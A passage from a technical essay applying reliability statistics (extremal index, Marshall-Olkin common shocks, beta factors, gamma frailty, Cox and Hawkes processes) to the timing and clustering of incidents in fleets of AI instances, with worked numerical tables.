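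The Poisson law can hold even when the bound is useless. Suppose someone puts 10,000 letters at random into 10,000 addressed envelopes. Each letter has a chance of 10⁻⁴ of reaching its own envelope, and each match affects the chances of all the others, so the neighbourhood of every letter is the whole pile. The bound is again 1.26. Yet the number of matches is almost exactly Poisson, and the chance that there are none agrees with exp(−1) to more than 35,000 decimal places. A single event that stopped the entire fleet would also make the bound useless, but the number of failures would then be far from Poisson.

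Weak dependence among all components may do little harm to the exponential limit, but a bound based on neighbourhoods does not distinguish it from strong dependence among all of them. Schuhmacher's approach suits a fleet better in principle because it separates the components that depend strongly on a given component from those that depend on it weakly. To use it, a developer would need to know how weak the weak dependence is.

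### Failures in short clusters

When one failure usually brings others soon afterwards, the number of failures is no longer close to Poisson, but the time to the first failure can still be close to exponential, with a lower rate. The theory behind this comes from the study of extreme values, such as floods and storms. Leadbetter gave it its standard form in 1983 in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*.

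Leadbetter considers a sequence of measurements X₁, X₂, … and the moments at which they exceed a high threshold. For a fleet, Xₜ could be the severity of the worst failure anywhere in the fleet during minute t, with an incident occurring when Xₜ exceeds the developer's severity threshold. The sequence must be *stationary*, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. Segers (2006) shows in *Rare events, temporal dependence, and the extremal index* that the measurements needn't be numbers, as long as it is specified which states count as failures.

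Let the period have n steps, and as n grows let the threshold rise so that the average number of exceedances stays at τ. If the measurements are independent, the chance of no exceedance tends to exp(−τ). The sequence has *extremal index* θ if, for every τ,

P(no exceedance in n steps) → exp(−θτ).

The index lies between 0 and 1. In most cases it is one divided by the average number of exceedances in a cluster.

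A *mixing condition* restricts dependence over long times. In Leadbetter's version, if two stretches of time are separated by a gap that is short compared with the whole period, whether one contains an exceedance must be almost independent of whether the other does. The condition does not limit dependence between measurements that are close together.

We can derive the factor θ by dividing the period into k blocks, each much longer than a cluster but much shorter than the period. The average number of failures in a block is τ/k, which equals the chance that the block has any failures multiplied by the average number in blocks that have some. That second average is 1/θ, so the chance that a block has any failures is θτ/k. Because the blocks are nearly independent, the chance that none of them has a failure is about (1 − θτ/k)ᵏ, which is close to exp(−θτ).

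In one of Leadbetter's examples, each independent value appears twice in a row, so exceedances come in pairs and the extremal index θ is 1/2. If exceedances average two a week, the chance of a week with none is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, compared with exp(−2), or 14 per cent, if they were independent.

Another example, which Leadbetter credits to L. de Haan, has clusters of varying length. An independent shock ηₜ arrives at each step, and its effect is multiplied by ρ < 1 at every later step, so Xₜ is the largest of ηₜ, ρηₜ₋₁, ρ²ηₜ₋₂ and so on. The chance that a shock exceeds a high level x is about 1/x, so a shock that exceeds the threshold has a chance ρ of still exceeding it one step later and ρ² two steps later. The average cluster has 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) exceedances, and θ is 1 − ρ. An AI instance could produce the same pattern if its operator kept restarting it on the task that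 had made it fail. If four out of five restarts immediately failed again, the average cluster would have five failures and θ would be 0.2. Drenick's fifth premise excludes such restarts, and the extremal index measures the clustering they cause when that premise is dropped.

Leadbetter proved that the clusters form a Poisson process, with an average of θτ clusters in the period. The stream of individual failures is then *compound Poisson*, meaning that each point of a Poisson process stands for a random number of failures. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, write the number of failures as D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N, where N is the Poisson number of clusters and the D's are their independent sizes. According to *Inference for the limiting cluster size distribution of extreme values* (2008), no other limit is possible for a stationary sequence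 under suitable conditions on long-range dependence.

Segers shows that a proportion 1 − θ of the gaps between individual failures are practically zero, because they fall inside clusters, and that the rest are exponentially distributed with a mean 1/θ times the overall average gap. The coefficient of variation of all the gaps is √(2/θ − 1), which is above 1 whenever there are clusters. The table applies these formulas to fleets that each average one failure a week, and assumes that cluster sizes follow a geometric distribution, as in de Haan's example.

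| Average cluster size | θ | Average wait for first failure | Chance of four weeks without failure | Coefficient of variation of gaps | Index of dispersion of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 week | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 weeks | 14% | 1.7 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 weeks | 45% | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 20 weeks | 82% | 6.2 | 39 |

With the right value of θ, the exponential law describes the time to the first incident in every row. Using the average failure rate instead would predict the first incident too soon, by a factor of 20 in the last row. A developer staffing a response team needs the last column, because the workload comes in bursts.

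These results treat all the failures in a cluster as happening at the same moment, which is reasonable if they occur within an hour and the next cluster is weeks away. If one input causes 100 failures scattered over a year, those failures share a cause but do not form a cluster in this sense.

### What the extremal index can miss

Correlation between successive measurements does not always produce clusters of extremes. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, discuss a sequence in which each value is φ times the previous one plus independent noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the extremal index is 1 for any φ between −1 and 1. If the noise follows a Student distribution with α degrees of freedom, which produces very large values more often, the index is 1 − |φ|^α, or 0.59 when φ = 0.8 and α = 4. A huge shock can keep the Student sequence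 above a very high threshold for several steps, whereas the normal sequence tends to rise only just above it and then fall back. Correlations that a developer measures among minor failures may therefore be a poor guide to whether severe ones will cluster.

The average cluster size can also mislead. Smith (1988), in *A counterexample concerning the extremal index*, built a sequence whose extremal index is 1/2 even though its exceedances approach a simple Poisson process, with only one exceedance at each point. A value near 1,000 usually lasts for one step, but once in 1,000 times it lasts for 1,001. A thousand clusters therefore contain about 2,000 exceedances, half of them in a single cluster. At higher values, the long clusters are rarer and longer. They vanish in the limit but still account for half of the average, which Abadi and colleagues call an escape of mass.

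Smith's example is artificial, but an AI fleet could have the same problem. A log of 100 clusters from Smith's sequence, at values near 1,000, has a 90 per cent chance of containing only isolated failures. Anyone who fitted a Poisson process to such a log would predict the next isolated failure well but underestimate the long-run number of failures by half.

The theory also assumes that the sequence is stationary, which may not be true of a fleet that doubles in size within months or gets new weights every quarter. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that Hüsler discussed in 1986 the difficulty of even defining the extremal index for non-stationary sequences. A failure rate that is unknown but the same for every instance violates a different assumption, the mixing condition, because it links periods that are far apart.

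Clusters may also grow with the fleet. If each cause brought down 1 per cent of all instances, an average cluster would have 100 failures in a fleet of 10,000 and 10,000 failures in a fleet of a million. The extremal index would tend to zero as the fleet grew, and the average number of failures would be almost useless for predicting how long the fleet would run before its first failure.

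## One cause that fails many instances at once

A *common shock* is a single event that makes many instances fail at the same moment. A faulty update, or the loss of a service that every instance needs, could stop the whole fleet in the same second. A common shock creates about the strongest dependence a fleet can have, yet in the standard model of common shocks the time to the first failure is exactly exponential.

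### Shocks that hit one component or several

Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, describe two components that fail only when a shock hits them. Shocks that destroy only the first component arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ₁, shocks that destroy only the second arrive with rate λ₂, and shocks that destroy both arrive with rate λ₁₂. The three processes are independent. For the first component to last beyond s and the second beyond t, no shock of the first kind may arrive before s, none of the second kind before t, and none of the third kind before the later of the two times. The chance of this is

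P(X > s, Y > t) = exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)).

Each lifetime on its own is exponential, with rate λ₁ + λ₁₂ for the first component and λ₂ + λ₁₂ for the second. But both lifetimes can end at the same instant, as when one jet engine explodes and destroys the engine beside it. This happens with probability λ₁₂/(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂), which is also the correlation between the two lifetimes.

In a larger system, every group of components has its own process of shocks that destroy exactly that group. Three components need seven rates, and n components need 2ⁿ − 1. Let λ_S be the rate for group S. The system has no failure before t if no shock of any kind arrives before t, and the processes are independent, so

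P(T > t) = Πₛ exp(−λ_S t) = exp(−t Σₛ λ_S).

The first-failure time T is therefore exponential, and its rate is the sum of the rates of all the shocks. This holds whether there are two components or ten thousand. Each shock's rate counts once in the sum, however many components the shock destroys. If somebody replaces failed components immediately, the shocks keep arriving as before, so the later gaps between failures are exponential too.

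Other kinds of dependence can break the exponential law. In one model that Marshall and Olkin take from the statistician E. J. Gumbel, the chance that one component lasts beyond time x and the other beyond time y is exp(−x − y − δxy). Each component has an exponential lifetime with mean 1, but the series system has a hazard of 2 + 2δt, which rises with age.

Marshall and Olkin also derive their law from an assumption about ageing, without mentioning shocks. Suppose two components have both survived to age t, and the chance that they last s₁ and s₂ longer is the same as when they were new. If each lifetime is also exponential, the joint distribution must be the one above. The ageing assumption is plausible for a fleet with fixed weights and constant operating conditions. It would be wrong if the failure rate were unknown or changed over time, because a long period without failures would then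 be evidence that the rate is low.

### The beta factor

Nobody could estimate a separate rate for every possible group in a fleet of 10,000. Nuclear safety analysts often keep only two kinds of shock, those that fail one component and those that fail all of them. K. N. Fleming, the engineer behind the pipe model described earlier, proposed this simplification in 1975. The *beta factor*, β, is the share of a component's hazard that comes from the common cause. If each instance has hazard h, shocks to that instance alone arrive at rate (1 − β)h, and shocks to the whole fleet arrive at rate βh. Fleet failures, in the sense of moments when at least one instance fails, then have the rate

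n(1 − β)h + βh.

The table applies this to 10,000 instances, each with a hazard of 10⁻⁴ per week. It assumes that failed instances restart immediately.

| β | Mean time to first failure | Expected instance failures per week | Mean time between common shocks | Index of dispersion of weekly instance failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 week | 1 | none occur | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 weeks | 1 | 100,000 weeks | about 1,000 |
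| 0.5 | 2 weeks | 1 | 20,000 weeks | about 5,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 weeks | 1 | 10,000 weeks | 10,000 |

The first-failure time is exactly exponential in every row. To get the variance of the weekly count, we multiply the rate of each kind of shock by the square of the number of instances it causes to fail, and add the results. For β = 0.1, this gives 0.9 × 1² + 0.00001 × 10,000², or 1,000.9.

Correlation delays the first failure and makes it larger on average, both by the same factor, because the rate of fleet failures multiplied by the average number of instances in each must equal one instance a week. With β = 0.5, fleet failures happen half as often as they would if instances failed independently, and each involves two instances on average. That average is misleading, because about 9,999 in 10,000 fleet failures involve a single instance and the remaining one involves every instance.

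Adding up the instances' failure rates gives the right number of instance failures, but it overstates how often the fleet fails and understates how bad a failure can be. For β = 0.5, the sum gives a fleet failure every week, twice the true frequency. Anyone who treated the instances as independent would also dismiss the possibility of all 10,000 failing at once, which has a chance of about 0.26 per cent a year. The same caution applies to nuclear piping. Collins and Huzurbazar point out that Fleming's model implicitly assumes that one can add up the failure rates of pipe elements to get a rate for the plant. If one event can burst several elements, the sum overstates how often the plant has a pipe failure.

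The error is reversed when someone uses the fleet's log to estimate the risk from one instance. Suppose the log has one line for each fleet failure and doesn't record how many instances failed. With β = 0.5, the log gains a line every two weeks. A user who divided that rate by 10,000 would estimate an instance's hazard at half its true value.

If β is small, the log would probably contain no sign of the common cause. With β = 0.1, a common shock arrives on average once in about 1,900 years. Five years of records would almost certainly show only isolated failures, at a rate of 0.9 a week, and the weekly counts would have an index of dispersion near 1. Common shocks, though absent from those records, would account for a tenth of the expected instance failures and 99.9 per cent of the variance in weekly counts. A reader of a log of Smith's sequence can be misled in the same way.

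### Shocks that fail only some instances

A common cause need not fail every instance it reaches. Marshall and Olkin also consider shocks that each component has some chance of surviving. If that chance does not depend on what happened before the shock, the lifetimes follow the same law as when every shock is fatal, but with different rates.

Suppose each shock to the fleet has a 1 per cent chance of failing each instance, independently of the others. Such shocks must arrive 100 times as often as shocks that fail every instance to contribute the same hazard to each instance. With β = 0.1, one arrives every 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, and fails about 100 instances. The mean time to first failure is still 1.11 weeks, but the index of dispersion is 11 instead of about 1,000. With β = 1, the mean time to first failure is 100 weeks instead of 10,000.

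The beta factor alone therefore determines neither the timing nor the size of fleet failures. An alternative, the alpha-factor model, has a parameter αₖ for each k, which is the share of failure events in which exactly k components fail together. In the fleet with β = 0.1 and shocks that make every instance fail, common shocks cause a tenth of each instance's failures but only one in 90,000 of the fleet's failure events. A developer who read the second figure as a beta factor would greatly underestimate the importance of the common cause.

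Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* reports that risk assessments of commercial nuclear plants mostly use the alpha-factor model or the related multiple Greek letter model. These models are practical for a group of four pumps. For a fleet, a developer would have to group the possible failure sizes into a few classes, such as one instance, one customer's instances and all instances.

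### When the common cause dominates

The fleet behaves like a single component only when β is 1 or extremely close to it. With β = 0.99, the mean time to first failure is 99 weeks, and 99 per cent of fleet failures still involve only one instance. The common cause accounts for half of fleet failures only when β reaches about 0.9999, because any of the 10,000 instances can fail alone, while failures of the whole fleet come from a single source.

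The timing of the common cause matters in proportion to its share of fleet failures. Let C(t) be the chance that it has not struck by time t. If the individual shocks still arrive at a constant rate, the chance that the fleet has no failure before t is

exp(−n(1 − β)ht) × C(t).

The common cause enters this formula like one more component in series, so we can check it against the fourth premise of Drenick's theorem, that no component has more than a vanishing share of the total rate. With β = 0.1, the common cause has a share of one in 90,000, so the first-failure time will be very nearly exponential whatever the form of C(t). With β = 1, the first-failure time has the distribution of the common cause, which need not be exponential.

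Scheduled software releases are a likely exception. Suppose that a developer releases an update every 13 weeks, that each release has a 20 per cent chance of containing a fault that stops the whole fleet at once, and that nothing else causes failures. The mean time from just after a release to the first failure is 65 weeks. An exponential distribution with that mean would give any four-week period a 94 per cent chance of passing without failure. The true chance is 100 per cent if the period contains no release and 80 per cent if it contains one. If only one release in a hundred were faulty, an exponential curve would fit the waiting times well over decades, but every failure would still fall on a release day.

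A common shock can also take a system of aging components out of equilibrium. If the shock makes somebody replace all the components on the same day, their ages restart from zero together.

### The error from assuming independence

Statisticians have measured the error from assuming that dependent components are independent. In *Effects of Assuming Independent Component Failure Times, If They Are Actually Dependent*, Moeschberger and Klein (1985) compared the true mean life of a series system with the mean life predicted under independence, for systems of two components with exponential lifetimes. If two equal components always fail together, the system lasts twice as long as predicted, an error of 100 per cent. If one component has twice the hazard of the other and the dependence is as strong as possible, the error is 50 per cent. The error is smaller because the weaker component usually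 fails first, so the other has less effect on the system's life.

The error from assuming independence is smaller while the system is still likely to be working. For two equal components that always fail together, assuming independence gives a survival probability of 90 per cent when the true figure is 95 per cent, and 50 per cent when the true figure is 71 per cent. Dependence can also shorten a system's life. If a long life for one of two equal components goes with a short life for the other, their mean time to first failure can be up to 39 per cent shorter than if they were independent. Moeschberger and Klein found that even weak correlations, between −0.2 and 0.25, could produce errors of around 10 per cent.

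Klein and Moeschberger (1986), in *The Independence Assumption for a Series or Parallel System*, examined the same question for lifetimes that follow Marshall and Olkin's law. For two components in series under that law, the relative error in mean life from assuming independence equals the correlation between the lifetimes. If β = 0.1 for two equal components, the correlation is about 0.053, so the system lasts on average about 5.3 per cent longer than predicted under independence.

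In a fleet, the possible error is far larger. Ten thousand instances that always fail together have a mean time to first failure 10,000 times as long as independence predicts. The correlation between pairs of instances is not enough to calculate the error. With β = 0.5, any two instances' lifetimes have a correlation of one third, and the mean time to first failure is two weeks. Another of Gumbel's models, which Moeschberger and Klein also tested, can be extended to n equal instances. The chance that none has failed by time t is then exp(−n^(1/m)·ht), where m = 1 means independence. The same correlation of one third requires m to be about 1.44, which gives a mean time to first failure of about 16 weeks. In this model, no two instances fail at the same moment, and the dependence can come from a random factor that raises or lowers every instance's hazard together.

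Data on first failures alone may not reveal the dependence. Moeschberger and Klein note that several authors had shown that observations of series systems cannot distinguish dependent from independent component lifetimes without further assumptions. The observer sees when each system fails and which component caused it, but not how long the other components would have lasted. A regulator who withdrew every model after its first incident would have records of this kind. Incidents that hit several instances at once would reveal a common shock, but without such incidents the regulator could not tell from the records whether the instances' lifetimes were dependent.

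### How nuclear engineers handle common causes

Engineers first worried about common causes in parallel systems, where the effect is much greater than in series systems. *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (Apostolakis, 1975) discusses an earlier calculation by E. P. Epler for the protection channels that shut down a nuclear reactor. Epler assumed that each channel fails by itself at a rate of 0.1 a year and that a common cause fails all of them at a rate of 0.01 a year, which makes β about 0.09. Technicians test the channels every tenth of a year. The chance that all the channels fail independently between tests is about 10⁻⁴ with two channels and 10⁻⁸ with four. The chance of a common failure is 10⁻³ in either case, so adding channels barely reduces the total.

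If the same four channels were in series, the common cause would account for only 0.01 of 0.41 failures a year, or about 2 per cent. Apostolakis concludes that one can ignore common shocks in a series system if they are much rarer than the components' individual failures added together. This criterion concerns only how often the system fails, so it is a reasonable guide for a regulator who counts incidents, but not for an insurer who pays for every instance that fails.

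A business that has three instances do the same job as a safeguard depends on a parallel system within the fleet. With the hazard in the table, the chance that all three fail in the same week is 10⁻¹² if the instances are independent, but about 10⁻⁵ if β is 0.1. That is ten million times as likely, even though the same β delays the fleet's first failure by less than a day.

The usual remedy is diversity. Apostolakis's examples are different types of equipment, physical separation and having more than one operator review the work of staff. He also expresses the rate of common failures as the rate of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that such an event destroys all the components. Engineers can lower that chance even for events they can't make rarer, such as earthquakes.

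Diversity among the models in a fleet reduces the number of instances that can fail at once, but it also brings the first failure sooner. Suppose a developer divides the 10,000 instances equally between two models whose common shocks are independent, and every instance keeps the same hazard and the same β. Common shocks then come twice as often, and each causes 5,000 instances to fail instead of 10,000. The expected number of instance failures is still one a week. With β = 0.1, the index of dispersion falls from about 1,000 to about 500, and the first failure comes slightly sooner on average. With β = 1, the mean time to first failure falls from 10,000 weeks to 5,000. A developer who wanted only to postpone the first incident would therefore have a reason to avoid diversity.

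Estimating β is harder than using it. Apostolakis doubted that data from one plant could be applied to another, because plants built for the same purpose still differ and a new kind of multiple failure may be unique to one of them. He expected engineers to rely mainly on judgement. Since then, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has built a database of common-cause failures, and several countries began pooling their records in 1994 because such events are rare. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses American data from 2006 to 2020 to estimate separate parameters for different components and ways of failing, such as pumps that fail to start and pumps that fail while running.

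Even 15 years of national data can be too little to estimate common-cause failures well. Ma and Kvarfordt had to correct a set of estimates for the turbine-driven pumps that supply emergency water to a reactor's steam generators, because the first version included plants with only one such pump, where a common-cause failure of several pumps is impossible. Only five reactors had two or more. Those five had no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure in each category, so the corrected estimates were almost the same as the analysts' prior values. A developer with one fleet and a few years of logs would have even less evidence about shocks that stop every instance.

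## Failure rates that are shared, that change, or that rise after a failure

Instances can depend on one another even if no common shock ever makes them fail at the same moment. All of them may be more prone to failure than their developer believes, all may become riskier in the same month, or a failure in one may raise the failure rate of others.

### An unknown rate that every instance shares

Lindley and Singpurwalla (1986) point out in *Multivariate distributions for the life lengths of components of a system* that components in the same environment do not fail independently, because a harsh environment makes all of them more likely to fail early. A weakness in shared weights could have the same effect. Let Λ be the failure rate a developer expects for the whole fleet, and let the true rate be ZΛ, where the multiplier Z is constant over time and the same for every instance. For any given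 value of Z, the instances fail independently and the chance of no failure before time t is exp(−ZΛt). Anyone who doesn't know Z has to average this probability over the possible values of Z.

Statisticians usually give Z a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape k, mainly because the average then has a simple form:

P(T > t) = E[exp(−ZΛt)] = (1 + Λt/k)⁻ᵏ.

The standard deviation of Z is 1/√k, so a small k means great uncertainty about the rate. As k grows, the formula approaches exp(−Λt). For finite k, it is called the Lomax or Pareto type II law. *A Laplace-based perspective on conditional mean risk sharing* (2026) obtains this law for exponential risks that share a gamma factor. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) obtains it for the times between failures in a study of machines at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service.

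With k = 4, one fleet in ten has a multiplier below 0.44 and one in ten has one above 1.67. The chance of no failure by Λt = 3, when the developer would have expected three failures, is 1.75⁻⁴, or 0.107, compared with 0.050 under the exponential law. By Λt = 10, the chance of no failure is about 150 times the exponential value, though still under 1 per cent. The mean time to first failure is a third longer than 1/Λ, and its coefficient of variation is √(k/(k − 2)), or 1.41.

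Adding instances does not restore the exponential law. A larger fleet has a larger Λ and fails sooner, but the distribution keeps its shape because all instances share the multiplier Z. If each of 10,000 instances had its own independent multiplier with k = 4, the high and low values would average out, and the chance of no failure by Λt = 3 would again be 0.050.

A single fleet, however, has only one value of Z, so a developer who runs it for years will see exponential gaps with mean 1/(ZΛ) and a coefficient of variation near 1. The developer will notice only that the rate differs from the forecast. The departure from the exponential law appears only when somebody compares fleets, or successive versions of a model, that have different values of Z. Across many fleets with k = 4, the times to first failure have the coefficient of 1.41 given above. If all the fleets are instead watched for the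 same long period and every gap is pooled, the coefficient is 1.29, because fleets with high rates contribute more gaps.

The number of failures in a given fleet is Poisson with mean ZΛt, but across fleets its variance is Λt(1 + Λt/k), so the index of dispersion is 1 + Λt/k. The index grows without limit as the period gets longer. With k = 4 and an average of one failure a week, the index is 1.25 for weekly counts and 14 for yearly counts.

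The gamma distribution is convenient, but it may describe AI models poorly if a few versions are much worse than the rest. For example, if 99 versions in 100 have a multiplier of 0.5 and the remaining one has a multiplier of 50.5, the mean is still 1, but that one version accounts for about half of all expected failures. The chance of no failure by Λt = 3 is 22 per cent. Most developers would see half the average rate and conclude that the average was too pessimistic.

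Uncertainty about Z also makes the hazard appear to fall. Under the gamma law, the hazard after a time t without failure is Λ/(1 + Λt/k). For a fleet with k = 4 and an expected rate of one failure a week, the hazard falls from one a week to 0.5 after four weeks without failure and 0.25 after twelve. It falls because a quiet spell is evidence that Z is low, not because any instance has become safer. A regulator who began with an average for all fleets would therefore be right to lower the estimate for this one.

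### Proschan's aircraft

Proschan's *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted 2000) gave the classic example of the effect, using the times of successive failures of the air-conditioning systems on a group of Boeing 720 jets. When Proschan pooled the intervals from all the aircraft, the hazard seemed to fall with time since the last repair, as if the equipment improved with use.

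*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes how Proschan explained this. Proschan first tested each aircraft's failure times for a trend and found no significant trend when he combined the results. A similar test gave no reason to reject an exponential law for each aircraft, with a rate that could differ between aircraft. He then used a theorem he had proved with Barlow and Marshall, that a mixture of different exponential laws always has a falling hazard. Short intervals come from aircraft with both high and low failure rates, but an interval that has already lasted a long time probably comes from an aircraft with a low rate. The pooled data gave a p-value of 0.007 against the hypothesis that all the aircraft had the same exponential law.

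The effect is modest. Statisticians often reanalyse a version of the data with 213 intervals from 13 aircraft. A mixture of two exponential laws fitted to this version has means of about 48 and 130 hours, with slightly under half of the intervals in the group with the shorter mean. The mixture's coefficient of variation is 1.18, not far from 1. An analyst with 20 intervals instead of 213 could easily have missed the difference.

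Lindqvist fitted a more general model that allows for three departures from a single Poisson process: intervals that are not exponential, rates that differ between aircraft, and a trend over time. The fit was still consistent with exponential intervals for each aircraft. The multipliers had an estimated variance of about 0.11, which corresponds to a k of about 9. But Lindqvist also found a slight trend (p = 0.022) that Proschan's tests had not detected. The estimated failure rate rises by about 12 per cent each time an aircraft's operating time doubles.

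One aircraft's record provides much less evidence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, analysed the failures of aircraft 7913 with a model in which each interval between failures tends to be longer or shorter than the last by a constant factor. They estimated that the intervals were lengthening by about 1.4 per cent per failure, but the 95 per cent interval for the factor included 1, which would mean no trend. The exponential law scored better than the Weibull on two standard model-selection criteria, but a formal test could not reject the Weibull either.

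For AI systems, each aircraft corresponds to a whole fleet or to one version of a model, not to an instance. A public list that pools incidents from many developers could show a coefficient of variation above 1 even if every fleet followed the exponential law. Readers could tell that this had happened only if they knew which fleet each incident came from.

### A shared rate that changes over time

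A fleet's rate may also change while it is running, perhaps because customers give it new kinds of work or attackers find a new technique. If the rate itself varies at random, and failures form a Poisson process once its path is known, the result is a *Cox process*, also called a doubly stochastic Poisson process. D. R. Cox discussed such processes in a talk to the Royal Statistical Society in 1955, in which, Lindqvist writes, most of the topics came from problems in the clothing industry. If M(t) is the rate added up from 0 to t, then

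P(T > t) = E[exp(−M(t))] and Var N(t) = E[M(t)] + Var M(t).

The second formula shows that a varying rate can only increase the variance of the counts. An unknown constant rate is the special case M(t) = ZΛt.

Take a fleet that averages 0.5 incidents a week for 90 per cent of the time and 5.5 a week for the other 10 per cent. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5, or one a week, so the mean gap is one week. If each spell is long compared with the gaps, 55 per cent of the gaps fall in busy spells and have a mean of 1/5.5 weeks, while 45 per cent fall in quiet spells and have a mean of two weeks. Both groups are exponential. The mean square of all the gaps is

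2 × (0.55 × (1/5.5)² + 0.45 × 2²) = 3.64,

so the variance is 2.64 and the coefficient of variation is about 1.6.

This departure shows up in the log of a single fleet, because the fleet passes through both conditions, but it is less visible in the time to first failure. Someone who starts watching at a random moment will probably start in a quiet spell. The average wait is about 1.8 weeks, with a coefficient of variation of only about 1.1. The chance of four weeks without an incident is 12 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a constant rate of one a week.

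If the spells are long, their exact length does not affect the gap formula, but it does affect the counts. When spell lengths are exponentially distributed, with averages of 10 weeks for busy spells and 90 for quiet ones, the index of dispersion is about 3.2 for weekly counts and 35 for yearly counts. It levels off at 41.5 over very long periods, whereas for an unknown constant rate it grows without limit.

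Fast changes in the failure rate matter much less. If the same fleet had busy spells of an hour and quiet spells of nine hours, its rate would average out between one incident and the next, and the long-run index would be only 1.02. A daily cycle in a model's number of users will therefore hardly affect the timing of incidents that happen once a week.

The averaging fails if the bursts are extreme as well as short. Singpurwalla and Youngren (1989), in *Multivariate Life Distributions Induced by Gamma Process Environments*, model the dependence that comes from an unknown common environment with a gamma process, a random quantity that grows by jumps. If all instances share an accumulated hazard that follows this process, with shape a·t and rate b, the chance that none of n instances has failed by time t is (1 + n/b)⁻ᵃᵗ. This equals exp(−a·t·ln(1 + n/b)), so the first-failure time is exactly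 exponential. A jump in the hazard is a common shock, because it can make many instances fail at once.

Developers can correct for some known changes, such as growth in the size of the fleet. Pandey and colleagues explain that Azure once tracked the total time its customers' virtual machines were down, which tends to rise as the service grows. Azure now uses an "Annual Interruption Rate", the number of interruptions a customer can expect from running 100 virtual machines for a year. An AI developer could similarly measure the gaps between incidents in instance-weeks instead of calendar weeks. If each instance has a constant hazard and the instances are independent, these gaps will be exponentially distributed even while the fleet doubles in size. This doesn't correct for changes in each instance's hazard.

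### Failures that cause more failures

An AI agent that fails might pass a corrupted file or a misleading message to others and so raise their hazard. The standard model of such contagion is the *Hawkes process*, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Laub, Taimre and Pollett (2015), in *Hawkes Processes*, give earthquakes and their aftershocks as an example, along with gang violence and bank defaults. The failure rate at time t is

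λ₀ + Σᵢ g(t − tᵢ),

where λ₀ is a constant background rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier failures, and g says how much a failure raises the rate at each later time. Usually g starts high and dies away.

The process can be pictured as a set of family trees. Background failures arrive as a Poisson process with rate λ₀. Each failure, background or triggered, directly triggers a Poisson number of others with mean r, the *branching ratio*, which is the total area under g. A background failure has r children on average, r² grandchildren and so on, so if r is below 1, its family has an average of 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) members. The long-run failure rate is then λ₀/(1 − r), and a fraction r of failures are triggered by earlier ones. If r is above 1, the rate grows exponentially.

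Laub and colleagues report that over a long period t the count has a mean of λ₀t/(1 − r) and a variance of λ₀t/(1 − r)³. The index of dispersion therefore tends to 1/(1 − r)². With r = 0.5, clusters average two failures and the index is 4. Iversen's geometric batches of telephone calls have the same average size but an index of only 3. The difference comes from the sizes of the clusters, which in a Hawkes process follow the Borel distribution, as *Conditional Uniformity and Hawkes Processes* (2022) explains:

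P(size = m) = exp(−rm)(rm)ᵐ⁻¹/m!.

With r = 0.5, 61 per cent of clusters contain a single failure, but 1.4 per cent contain ten or more. With r = 0.9, the average cluster contains ten failures and the index is 100.

If a fleet starts with no recent failures, contagion does not affect its first failure, because no earlier failure has raised the rate. The time to that failure is exactly exponential with mean 1/λ₀, for any r. A fleet with λ₀ = 0.5 a week and r = 0.5 waits two weeks on average for its first failure but averages one failure a week in the long run, so estimating its long-run rate from first failures alone would give half the true value.

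How much the gaps between failures vary depends on how quickly one failure triggers the next. If this takes minutes, the gaps have a coefficient of variation of 1.73, the same as for the clusters with an extremal index of 0.5 described earlier. If the delays are exponential with a mean of ten weeks, the families overlap so much that the coefficient of variation and the index of dispersion of weekly counts are both only about 1.07. The index rises to 2.9 for yearly counts and still approaches 4 over longer periods. Slow contagion can therefore produce gaps that look exponential in a log that covers a few months.

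The table compares four fleets that each average one failure a week. The fleet with a changing rate is the one in the example above, with busy spells of 10 weeks and quiet spells of 90. The fleet with contagion has r = 0.5 and an average delay of one day, and it starts with no recent failures. The row for the unknown rate applies across many fleets, since failures in any one fleet would follow a Poisson process.

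| Source of dependence | Mean wait for first failure | Chance of four weeks without failure | Coefficient of variation of gaps | Index of dispersion, weekly counts | Index of dispersion, yearly counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 week | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown shared rate, k = 4 | 1.3 weeks | 6% | 1.3 | 1.25 | 14 |
| Changing shared rate | 1.8 weeks | 12% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 35 |
| Contagion | 2 weeks | 14% | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4 |

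The changing rate and the contagion are almost indistinguishable by the gaps between failures and by weekly counts. Their yearly counts are very different, because a busy spell of ten weeks can raise the number of failures in a whole year, whereas contagion that lasts a day produces weeks with many failures.

### One record, two explanations

An unknown rate can even have exactly the same probabilities as a form of contagion. Pfeifer, in *Pólya-Lundberg Process*, describes a process in which the failure rate at time t, after n failures so far, is

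Λ(1 + n/k)/(1 + Λt/k).

The rate rises with each failure and falls with each day without one. With Λ = 1 a week and k = 4, the rate after four weeks is 0.5 a week if there have been no failures and 1.5 if there have been eight. Eggenberger and Pólya described a similar scheme in 1923, using an urn of white and black balls. Whoever draws a ball puts it back with extra balls of the same colour, so each white ball drawn makes another more likely. With many draws and a small chance of white on each, the number of white balls drawn has the same distribution as the number of failures.

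But this process is also the gamma mixture from the start of this section. A fleet with a fixed, unknown Z has the same chance of producing any given record as a fleet in which failures actually raise the rate by this formula. When Z is fixed, a failure changes only what an observer should believe about Z, not the fleet itself. Lindqvist notes that, in general, one cannot really distinguish a hidden difference in rates from a dependence on past failures in a single process.

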